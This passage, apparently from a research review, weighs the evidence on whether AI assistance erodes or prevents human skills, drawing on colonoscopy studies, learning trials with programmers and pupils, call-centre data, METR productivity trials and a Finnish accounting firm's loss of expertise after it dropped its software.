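*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital put AI in half its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The same doctors worked with and without AI throughout. There were 53 of them, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), and none were novices. The researchers matched patients from the two kinds of room on characteristics such as age, sex and reason for the examination, which left 2,356 in each group.

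*Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, a 2025 conference abstract by Misawa, Kudo and colleagues on the same study, reported an ADR of 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without it. Okumura and colleagues concluded that detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Doctors whose ADR was at least 25% before the AI arrived seemed to improve, while those below 25% showed no significant change.

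These conclusions come from a cumulative sum chart, which tracks performance against a fixed standard. In a simplified version with a standard of 25%, the line rises by 0.25 after every examination and drops by 1 whenever the doctor finds an adenoma. At an ADR of 25%, the line stays level on average. At 38% it drops by 13 for every 100 examinations, and at 32% by 7. If a doctor's ADR fell from 38% to 32%, as large a decline as the Polish one, the line would still slope downward, indicating performance above the standard. The chart is good at showing that a group remains above a standard, but it can miss a decline among people who started well above it.

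For the doctors with a low ADR, the line stayed between the limits for acceptable and unacceptable performance. On charts of this type, that usually means there is not yet enough data to tell whether performance is acceptable. The 2,356 examinations without AI also work out to only about 44 per doctor over three years.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter by Henry and East (2026), pointed out that doctors had found a larger number of dangerous growths in the group without AI, and suggested that the AI might distract doctors with trivial ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team reported 79 highly abnormal adenomas without AI and 72 with it, and 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. The two groups were the same size, so the difference in adenomas is negligible. It looks larger in the letter's percentages, 4.6% and 3.0%, apparently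 because they are shares of the growths found and not of the patients. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, since chance would produce one that large only about 4% of the time.

The Japanese team argued that cancers averaging 2 cm across are too big for AI to affect whether a doctor sees them, so the patients in the two groups probably differed in ways the matching did not capture. This is plausible, but it weakens their main result, because if patients with more disease tended to go to the rooms without AI, unaided ADR would be higher than the doctors' skill alone would produce.

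An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called the study the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors, but noted that the team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also mistakenly said that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, when the Polish study included only experienced ones.

### Norway: before, during and after

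*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics who worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 examinations in each phase, and together they did 5,013 between November 2021 and June 2025. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

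The Norwegian researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, rather than measuring ADR. Polyp size was judged by comparison with an instrument in the picture. The national registry uses this measure because it does not require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed | Odds ratio, after against before |
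|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Pedersen and colleagues reported no deskilling, but their results don't rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio starts at 0.76. The original 28.3% corresponds to odds of 0.283/0.717, or 0.395. Multiplying by 0.76 gives odds of 0.300, which is 0.300/1.300, or 23%. The result is compatible with a fall of five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland, and also with a rise to about 31%.

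The two studies disagree less than the headlines "deskilling" and "no deskilling" suggest. Their intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. If the measures were interchangeable, a true fall from 28% to between 23% and 26% would fit both studies. If AI had the same effect in the two countries, chance would produce estimates this far apart about 7% of the time.

Results for individual doctors are much less certain. Pedersen and colleagues report that three of the experienced doctors "deskilled" and three "upskilled", but they based these labels on the raw change in each doctor's rate. With 100 examinations in each phase and a rate near 28%, chance alone can easily move a doctor's rate by up to 12 percentage points. One experienced doctor's rate rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, with only 47 examinations in the last phase. Without that doctor, the group's rate would have fallen from 29.6% to 27.2%, instead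 of from 28.3% to 27.2%.

The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it, and a few found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who paid little attention to the AI were unlikely to become dependent on it, so the Norwegian study may have been a weak test of what happens to experienced doctors who do rely on it.

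### Testing during AI use and after it

The Polish researchers tested doctors without AI during a period when they still regularly used it at work, while the Norwegian researchers tested doctors who no longer had it. Deskilling should lower the results in both situations, at least until practice restores the skill, but disengagement should lower them only while doctors still regularly use AI.

Disengagement would produce a fall in Poland and no clear fall in Norway, as the studies found. Pedersen and colleagues similarly suggest that the effect may disappear over time once the AI is gone. The difference in practice also supports disengagement as the explanation. Norwegian doctors used AI in all the examinations of the second phase, while the Polish doctors still did nearly half of theirs without it. If lack of practice were the cause, the Norwegians should have lost more skill.

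However, the Norwegian data cannot show a recovery, because the researchers did not test anyone without AI during the second phase, so nobody knows whether the doctors' unaided performance had fallen. For the experienced group, the average examination in the last phase also took place about four months after the average examination with AI. If doctors were rusty for the first two weeks and then relearned, that would barely affect the result for the whole phase. Pedersen and colleagues do not give separate results for the first cases after the AI was removed.

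The Japanese result fits this explanation less well. Okumura and colleagues, like the Polish researchers, tested unaided work while AI was in regular use, but they saw no decline. A cumulative sum chart may have missed a modest one. Or the Japanese doctors may have adapted over three years, whereas the Polish study covered only the first few months. It is also possible that AI use didn't affect unaided skill in either country, and that the Polish clinics saw patients with fewer adenomas after January 2022.

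Differences in what each team counted may matter as much as timing. The Polish study counted 3 mm adenomas, which the Norwegian study did not. An 8 mm polyp of another type could count in Norway, but the Polish researchers left out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also lead to cancer. AI helps most with very small adenomas, so doctors are most likely to come to rely on it for these. If doctors missed more of these small adenomas but still found larger ones, ADR would fall in Poland, advanced adenomas there would remain steady, and the Norwegian measure would hardly change. The published results match all three predictions, but they would also match if AI had no effect and the Polish patients had changed.

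Yuichi Mori, a gastroenterologist at the University of Oslo, worked on all three projects, so the disagreement isn't between rival camps. Lenharo wrote in a July 2026 news report, *Is AI ruining our skills?*, that evidence suggests deskilling is starting to happen in medicine. For colonoscopy, that claim is stronger than the data support. The studies give some reason to think that doctors' unaided detection can get worse while they use AI regularly, but little reason to think that the loss persists after the AI is removed. Sánchez, whose last search was in August 2026, still classed the evidence for lost skill as a signal from a single before-and-after study, the Polish one. Budzyń and colleagues called for a much better test, a randomised crossover trial in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in random order.

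### Doctors who trained with AI

Beginners risk failing to acquire the skill. Orzeszko and colleagues studied six doctors in Kraków whose initial training included at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. Three had trained with AI and three without. The study compared each doctor's first 1,000 independent examinations, all done without AI.

The doctors who had trained with AI did better when working without it. Their ADR was 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the others, and they found sessile lesions in 12.5% of examinations, compared with 7.1%. They also took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, although the withdrawal time was missing for 38% of examinations. Orzeszko and colleagues think these doctors may have learned to inspect the bowel more thoroughly from the frequent alerts during training.

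This result is less certain than the 6,000 examinations suggest, because the study is about how doctors learn and had only three doctors in each group. Doctors' rates differ a great deal for reasons unrelated to AI. In the first phase in Norway, the rates of the seven less experienced doctors ranged from 22% to 46%. If the Kraków doctors varied as much, two groups of three would differ by five points or more at least a third of the time, even with identical training. The published confidence interval, 2.9 to 7.6 points, doesn't include this variation because it was calculated as if the examinations were independent. The paper also doesn't report that the doctors who trained with AI were chosen at random.

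The seven less experienced doctors in Norway had learned the basics before they used AI. With it, they found polyps of 5 mm or more in 39.5% of examinations, up from 31.9%. When they stopped using it, their rate was 36.3%, but the three doctors who had started with the lowest rates did only 56 examinations in total in the last phase, which pushed up the group's average. Adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 1.03, so the group was almost exactly where it had started. That figure is not adjusted for changes in the patients, who were older in the last phase and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. Doctors find more polyps in older patients and in those without the disease, so the figure could hide a small decline.

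Whether an unchanged rate is good news depends on how much these doctors would have improved anyway. The average examination in the last phase took place 17 months after the average one in the first, and doctors early in their careers might be expected to improve in that time. If so, the unchanged rate could mean that they failed to learn. But Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' ADR levelled off after about 300 colonoscopies, which would make an unchanged rate normal. Only a comparison with similar doctors who never used AI could show whether these doctors would have improved without it.

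So far there is no direct evidence that learning with AI leaves colonoscopy trainees less able to work alone, and the evidence that it makes them better is based on only three doctors.

### Existing minimum rates and practice without AI

Colonoscopy already has a threshold for skill, since international guidelines recommend an ADR of at least 25%. Zhou gives the current US target as 35%, and Poland has no official target. In the Polish figures, the doctors' ADR without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, while their ADR with AI was 25.3%. A clinic with these results that counted only its examinations with AI would have reported that it met the 25% minimum, even though its doctors no longer met it without AI.

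Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately. This would be fairly easy for a clinic that already records ADR, as long as it still does some examinations without AI and notes which ones. It would work better for clinics than for individual doctors, because 100 examinations are too few to distinguish a doctor with an ADR of 22% from one with an ADR of 28%.

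They also recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off, to preserve doctors' ability to detect polyps alone. They argue that doctors who can count on AI will shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel, and that this is harmless as long as they can still cope when the AI fails or misleads them. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* includes requirements for maintaining competence. Experts agreed on these requirements over several rounds of questions, known as a Delphi process, so they reflect professional judgement and not a measured relation between practice and skill.

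The Polish study is a reason to be cautious about practice without AI as a remedy. Its doctors already worked without AI in nearly half of their examinations, and if the fall was real, this much practice did not prevent it. More practice would help doctors who had lost the ability to find adenomas, but it might do little for doctors who still had the ability and used less of it when working without AI.

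## Beginners who learn with AI: programmers, pupils and call-centre staff

Beginners have no earlier score to compare against, so a study of whether AI keeps them from learning a skill needs a comparison group of similar people who learned the same task without AI. Researchers can assign learners to learn with or without AI at random, or look for an event that happened to divide people almost at random. The studies of colonoscopy trainees had either no such group or one of only three doctors.

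The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title word for failure to acquire, and treats a trial of programmers as the sharpest evidence for it.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe that trial, which they ran with the AI company Anthropic, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant, running on the 2024 model GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and could search the web. They then took a quiz without AI.

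The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Because there were so few participants, the 95% confidence interval is wide and works out at roughly 4 to 27 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did.

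The quiz tested debugging (finding and explaining errors), reading code and understanding concepts, but not writing code. The gap was largest in debugging, which matters for supervisory skill because an engineer who reviews AI-written code has to find the errors in it. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI getting more practice with errors. The median participant without AI ran into three errors while working, compared with one for the median participant with AI. Their explanation is plausible, but they had not planned the breakdown by question type in advance.

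The participants were new to Trio but not to programming. More than half had written code for at least seven years, although Anthropic's summary describes the group as mostly junior. Those without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so the result may also apply to experienced staff learning something new.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked.

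| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |

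The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 33%, while the twelve in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as those who had no AI. The participants chose how to use the AI, and people who ask about concepts may be keener or quicker learners to begin with, so the result doesn't show that beginners lose nothing if they ask for explanations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, points out the same weakness in those where researchers randomise access to AI and only observe how people use it.

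### Pupils with a chatbot or a guided tutor

One way around this problem is to randomise the kind of help. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did so in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils practised it and took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam question closely resembled a practice problem.

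The researchers assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. Some had only their notes and textbook. Others also had a chatbot running on GPT-4, much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had a guided tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. Teachers had given this tutor correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working paper by Bastani and colleagues, gives the average scores without AI and the adjusted differences. The other scores in this table are calculated from those figures.

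| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guided tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor. On the exam, pupils who had used the chatbot scored 17% (5.4 percentage points) lower than those without AI. The confidence interval for that loss runs from about 3% to 30%. For the tutor it runs from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7%, so any harm was small. A school that looked only at practice scores would have thought the tutor a huge success, even though pupils who used it did no better on the exam.

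Bastani and colleagues conclude that the chatbot did harm mainly because pupils used it as a crutch. Another possible explanation is that its wrong answers misled them. When the researchers sent it the pupils' most common message, a request for the answer, it solved the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. If wrong answers were the cause, pupils should have lost most on the exam questions that matched problems the chatbot got wrong. Logical errors, by far the more common kind, made no clear difference to the loss. The results favour the first explanation but don't settle it, because the estimated loss on problems that the chatbot always got right, 3.5 percentage points, is small enough to be due to chance. The trial also can't show which feature of the tutor protected the pupils, because the tutor both withheld answers and worked from correct solutions.

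The pupils did not notice the harm. Those who had used the chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor believed they had done better on the exam. Asking learners how much they have learned is therefore a poor way to detect failure to acquire skills.

### Fractions and reading after ten minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. About half, chosen at random, could ask GPT-5 for help during a series of problems, and GPT-5 had access to the solutions. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and skipping or answering wrongly did not affect their pay, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure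 of giving up.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in their first experiment. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. Exclusions, including those for inattention, removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only 6 of 191 from the group with it, so the comparison group lost many of its weakest members. The second experiment tested people before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved then shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The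 evidence that people solve fewer problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give up more, which rests mainly on the reading experiment.

Participants in the second experiment also reported how they had used the AI. Those who asked mainly for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. This resembles the pattern among the programmers, but it proves little, because people who use AI differently may also differ in other ways. People who had access to the AI but did not use it solved 89%, while people who never had access solved 77%. Both groups had worked alone, so most of that difference must come from the kind of person who declines help. The short test at the start, three easy fractions, had not detected this difference. The same caution applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who had asked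 for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not.

These adults had already learned fractions at school, so the experiments do not test only whether people fail to acquire a skill. The comparison group was warmed up, having just worked through a dozen problems unaided. The others had just lost a tool they were using, and skipping a problem in that situation is closer to disengagement than to a lack of skill. Nobody tested them again an hour or a day later, when any annoyance would have worn off.

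### Call-centre staff when the AI went down

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for an American software company. In late 2020, the company began giving staff an AI that suggested replies and linked to technical documents. The company could train only a few people each week, so colleagues in the same team received the AI at different times, and those still waiting served as a comparison group.

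With the AI, call-centre staff resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most experienced gained little speed and did slightly worse on quality. Staff with two months' experience who used the AI did as well as colleagues with more than six months' experience who didn't. These figures alone don't show whether staff had learned or were copying good suggestions.

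The AI sometimes broke down, for a few minutes to a few hours, and staff had to answer customers without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the major breakdowns as an unplanned test of unaided performance. Staff who had worked with the AI for only a month were hardly faster during a breakdown than before they got it. After three months they were clearly faster. The improvement appeared only among people who had followed many of the suggestions from the start, which fits the idea that they learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers reacted. But people willing to take suggestions may also learn faster anyway.

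The study cannot show how much of the gain staff kept. Chats were 15% to 25% shorter during breakdowns than before the AI, but only 10% to 15% shorter when the AI was working. Learning from the AI is unlikely to explain why staff were faster without it than with it. Breakdowns are rare and do not happen at random, so they probably coincided with easier chats. The study also recorded only how long these chats lasted, not whether they solved the customer's problem. The results are good evidence that unaided speed did not collapse, but weaker evidence that staff learned something lasting.

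### Why the results differ

| Study | What the AI provided | Time with the AI | Test without it | Unaided result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Code or explanations on request | Up to 35 minutes | Minutes later | Worse |
| Bastani and colleagues, chatbot | Answers, often wrong | Part of four 90-minute sessions | Same session | Worse |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | Hints | Part of four 90-minute sessions | Same session | No clear change |
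| Liu and colleagues | Correct answers on request | About 10 minutes | At once | Worse |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Suggested replies | Up to several months | During breakdowns | Apparently better |

The clearest difference is how much of the work people still did themselves. A pupil could copy an answer from the chatbot, but call-centre staff could not hand over a conversation in this way. Even when the AI was working, it made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, and on average staff followed only 38% of the suggestions they received. In Krakauer's model, the share of work they delegated stayed well below 1, so they never stopped practising.

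Feedback also differed, with and without the AI. A call-centre worker who tried a suggested reply saw at once how the customer responded. Before the AI, staff had received only brief weekly coaching, and managers often told them to be faster without explaining how. The AI gave them examples from the company's best performers. In Liu's experiments, everyone who answered wrongly saw the correct solution, with or without AI, so the comparison group already had feedback and the AI mainly let people avoid the effort. A beginner who would otherwise have a good teacher can lose more by using AI than one who would be left alone.

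The delay before the test is a less convincing explanation. On an immediate test, people may score badly because of a passing mood, or score well on facts they will forget by the next day. But two trials that tested people twice reached opposite results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote programs with or without AI, and those without it scored higher on a quiz, both immediately and later. At the later test, 12 of the 29 who had used AI could not recall any of their own code, compared with 1 of the 26 others. The students without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

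*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports the reverse. Students who could use AI while learning scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a test without it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. Some had broken the rules on the first test, but excluding them by various criteria still left an advantage of between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, the gains were concentrated among students who had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their advantage once they could no longer use it. These students also chose how to use the AI, so this comparison alone can't show that the kind of use caused the difference. Still, the guided-tutor study in Turkey, which assigned the kind of help at random, makes it likely that the kind of help matters.

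### Months of data about skills that take years

A junior engineer may need years to become a senior one, and none of these studies followed people long enough to show what kind of professional they became. Bastani's trial, the longest of the four in the table, ran for one term, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues had very few observations of workers more than five months after they received the AI.

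A short trial cannot distinguish slower learning from a lower ceiling on skill. In an invented example, three groups of trainees start at zero. The first group learns without AI and closes 10% of the remaining distance to a full score of 100 each month, applied continuously as in the decay curve. The second uses an AI tool and closes only 5% a month, but can still reach 100. The third uses a different AI tool and learns at 10% a month, but can never score above 60, perhaps because its trainees never meet the difficult cases.

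| Group | Score after 6 months | Score after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 45 | 100 |
| Slower learning with AI | 26 | 95 |
| Lower ceiling with AI | 27 | 60 |

A realistic trial could not detect a difference between the two AI groups after six months, but after five years one group has almost caught up and the other can't do the job. An employer could help the first group by lengthening the apprenticeship, but this would not help the second.

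*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a longer period, using records from 2018 to 2025 for 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Users whose practice more strongly matched a pattern associated with AI use improved more slowly, except those who had reached the rosters of two major international contests. The paper suggests that qualifying for a contest without AI selects people who use AI to supplement practice rather than replace it. However, users chose how to practise, and the site does not enforce any limit on AI, so its ratings may partly reflect AI-assisted work. The study is the best available hint about the longer term, but it cannot show how AI affected any of these programmers.

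### When the comparison group disappears

A longer trial would need people willing to work without AI for months or years, and they are becoming hard to find. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when studying productivity. Its first trial, in early 2025, involved 16 experienced developers, as Fortune reported. They submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

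METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder, but it thinks the main cause was that developers had come to expect more from AI.

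The raw results suggested that AI now saved the returning developers 18% of their time and the new ones 4%, but both confidence intervals included no saving. METR believes the true savings were probably larger, because the missing tasks were the ones where developers expected AI to help most. Suppose 100 tasks each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts 60 of them to nine hours and the other 40 to four, an average saving of 30%. If developers hold back 30 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps most, the measured saving is only 17%. Even perfect randomisation of the remaining tasks does not correct this, because it makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that developers submit.

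METR measured speed, not skill, but trials of learning face the same difficulty, which can bias their results in either direction. If people who depend heavily on AI refuse to enrol, they are missing from both groups, and the trial will probably understate the harm to beginners in general. If they enrol but drop out when they find out they must work without AI, they are missing only from the comparison group. That group then looks more skilled than it should, which makes the harm from AI look larger. Something similar happened in Liu's first experiment, through exclusions instead of dropouts.

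People who stay in the comparison group may also secretly use AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it. In the second, after stricter warnings, about 25% did. The researchers solved this by moving to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings. If AI lowers a learner's score by 17 points and 35% of the comparison group secretly learn with it, the measured gap falls to about 11 points. Secret use during the final test would distort the scores further.

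METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks that developers cannot choose for themselves. These changes would help with a trial of a few days, but less with a study of how beginners become experts, since few people would accept years without a tool that their colleagues have. Researchers could also assign each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, as a study of learning must, but METR expects that this would make it even harder to recruit a representative group. The call centre had a comparison group because the company could not give everyone the AI at once. An employer can deliberately create a comparison group by introducing a tool in stages and deciding the order by lot, but the comparison lasts only until the last group receives the tool.

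## An accounting firm that switched off its software

In 2015 a Finnish accounting firm withdrew, for business reasons, software that its staff had relied on for years. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs what followed.

The firm had nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units kept other companies' books. This included fixed-asset accounting, which means recording how buildings, machines and vehicles lose value each year. A Finnish company may write off an asset's cost at one rate in its accounts and at another for tax. If it writes off €10,000 of a machine's cost in its accounts but €25,000 for tax, its accountants must record the €15,000 difference and carry it forward. The official rules give little practical guidance, so accountants learn this work mainly by doing it.

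From 2008, specialised software did nearly all of the unit's fixed-asset accounting. It applied programmed rules, which the supplier updated whenever tax law changed, so it was not AI in today's sense. Accountants typed in an asset's price and depreciation method, and the software did the calculations, filled in a copy of the tax form and suggested answers to likely questions from the tax office. In 2015 managers moved all accounting to one general system, which had no functions for fixed assets. By then the unit had used the specialised software for seven years according to the 2023 article, or more than ten according to the researchers' earlier conference paper.

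The accountants went back to spreadsheets and struggled. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax figures. The old software had done this automatically, and some staff had not known it was necessary. The conference paper *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) quotes an accountant who said that the planners of the new system had dismissed this function as a "luxury feature". The firm had to hire consultants from the old software's supplier to trace the errors.

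### What the interviews can establish

The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people between November 2016 and September 2020. Thirteen worked at the firm, two at the software supplier and one at the national association of accounting firms. The project began as a general study of automation in accounting, but they changed its focus when three accountants mentioned that they could no longer manage fixed assets without the software. Because the researchers chose this focus after hearing about the problem, the case cannot show how common such problems are.

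Neither the firm nor the researchers tested anyone's skill. Most of the evidence is what people remembered, and the accountants had a reason to stress how hard the manual work was, because they had pleaded with managers for automatic functions in the new system. The missing entries and the consultants are stronger evidence, but they show only that the staff could not do the work, not that the staff had once been able to.

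That distinction matters because only four employees had first-hand experience of the problem. One of the accountants in the 2018 paper had never done the work by hand, so she had never acquired the skill. According to the 2023 article, two of the accountants had joined the department around the time the software arrived. The article still uses the term "skill erosion" throughout, because its definition includes skills that people were prevented from developing. This leaves perhaps two clear cases of deskilling. Disengagement does not explain them well, since the accountants had every reason to concentrate once the software was gone and still needed many months to relearn the work.

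### How reliance grew without anyone noticing

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill as a feedback loop. Accountants relied on the software because it saved time and made no visible mistakes. They became complacent and no longer followed what it did, kept up with tax law or checked its reports before sending them. Their skills faded, which made the manual task harder and the software more attractive. One accountant recalled copying the software's suggested answers into replies to the tax office.

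Managers were part of a similar loop. Because the unit had become more productive, they saw no reason to spend money on maintaining skills. They encouraged most accountants to attend outside training but did not require it, and they relied on one "key user" to keep the others up to date. The team leader later said that nobody had recognised the danger while the software was in use.

The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely used this feature. The researchers think the feature may even have increased reliance on the software, because staff felt reassured that an explanation was there if they needed one. An organisation that buys an AI tool with explanations should check whether anyone reads them.

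The loop is a plausible interpretation that nobody has tested. The researchers adapted an existing pattern from management theory, in which a quick fix weakens the lasting solution, and asked professional accountants whether the result made sense to them. The accountants' approval shows that they recognised the pattern, but it doesn't establish that each step caused the next. A simpler possible explanation is that lack of practice alone eroded the skills, since the software did almost everything from the first day. Usage records could help distinguish these explanations. If there was a loop, accountants should have checked fewer reports each year, whereas lack of practice alone could have eroded their skills even if checking dropped once and then stayed level.

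In a later article for a general audience, Rinta-Kahila (2024) reported that the accounting manager still considered such software highly beneficial and thought that complacency had caught the team off guard. The manager may be right, but neither study weighs the firm's seven years of faster work against the painful recovery that followed.

### What people forgot and what the firm lost

An organisation can lose the ability to do a task even if none of its staff forget anything. Suppose a task requires a score of 80 on an unaided test. In a team of ten, two people score 90 and eight score 40, so the average is 50 and the team can do the task. If the two experts leave, the average falls only to 40, but nobody is left who can do it. A team of ten people who all score 50 has the same average as the first team had at the start, but it could never do the task. Average scores are therefore a poor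 measure of what an organisation can do.

The accounting firm had this kind of weakness. The key user was unhappy with the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards. By then, most of the others had already lost their expertise. The table lists separately the things an organisation can lose, with a suggested measure for each.

| What can disappear | What happened at the firm | How to measure it |
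|---|---|---|
| Skill that people once had | An accountant with 15 years at the firm felt unsure how to do the task | Give the same people comparable cases each year without the software, and score the first cases separately |
| Skill that beginners should gain | One accountant had never done the task by hand | Use the same test to compare people hired before and after the software arrived |
| Knowledge of which steps exist | Nobody recorded the differences | Ask staff to list every step, then compare the list with the software's specification |
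| Written procedures | Staff studied the old software's manual and wrote guides of their own | Give the procedures to a competent accountant from elsewhere and count the cases they can complete |
| People who can teach | The key user left | Count the staff who pass the test and have trained someone else to pass it |
| Posts in which juniors learn | The software did the cases on which juniors could have learned | Count the cases that juniors do by hand each year while an expert checks them |

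The firm rebuilt much of what it had lost. Accountants worked out the old software's logic from its stored customer records, asked colleagues in other departments, and solved example cases together in workshops. Managers also sent them to outside courses and made attendance compulsory this time. According to the interviews, the accountants' skills were clearly improving by mid-2017.

The firm could recover because other people still knew how to do the work, including the supplier's consultants, the course teachers and the head of the unit. If a whole sector had automated the same task for a generation, a firm in this position might have only the supplier to ask.

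### An equation for an institution's competence

An institution's competence grows when people learn and keep what they learn, and shrinks when they leave or forget. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of how institutions keep control over the AI they adopt, writes this as

dC/dt = χI − D

where C is the competence the institution holds, I is the rate at which opportunities to learn come in, χ is the share of that learning it retains (between 0 and 1), and D is the rate of loss. Tran proposes the equation as a guide for designing studies and estimates none of its values. Anyone who uses it must first decide what to count. For the accounting firm, C could be the number of staff who can manage fixed assets unaided.

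In an invented example, a firm has 20 such people. Every year ten people start learning the task, half of them reach the standard and keep it, and five qualified people leave, so the number stays at 20. A year after the firm automates the task, the number has dropped to 17. At least three different changes could have caused this.

| What changed | χI − D | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Only four people started to learn | 0.5 × 4 − 5 = −3 | More training places |
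| Only a fifth of learners retained the skill | 0.2 × 10 − 5 = −3 | More unaided practice during training |
| Eight qualified people left or forgot | 0.5 × 10 − 8 = −3 | Refresher practice, or better reasons to stay |

The change in C gives only the net result, so a study needs separate data for each term. Measuring I requires records of how many people start to learn and how many cases they do without the software. Measuring χ requires an unaided test of every intake at the end of training and again a year or so later. Measuring D requires personnel records, repeat tests of qualified staff who stay, and a record of legal changes that make old knowledge useless. Tran separates avoidable losses from obsolescence because an institution has no reason to preserve a skill that nobody needs.

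Attendance records cannot be used as a substitute for χ. One accountant at the Finnish firm said she often stopped listening during internal training because the software would handle any change in the law. The firm could have recorded regular training while its staff retained almost none of it.

### Learning from senior staff

The terms of the equation also affect one another, because the people who leave are often the ones who teach. This matters most for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that experts cannot fully write down and juniors learn by working with them.

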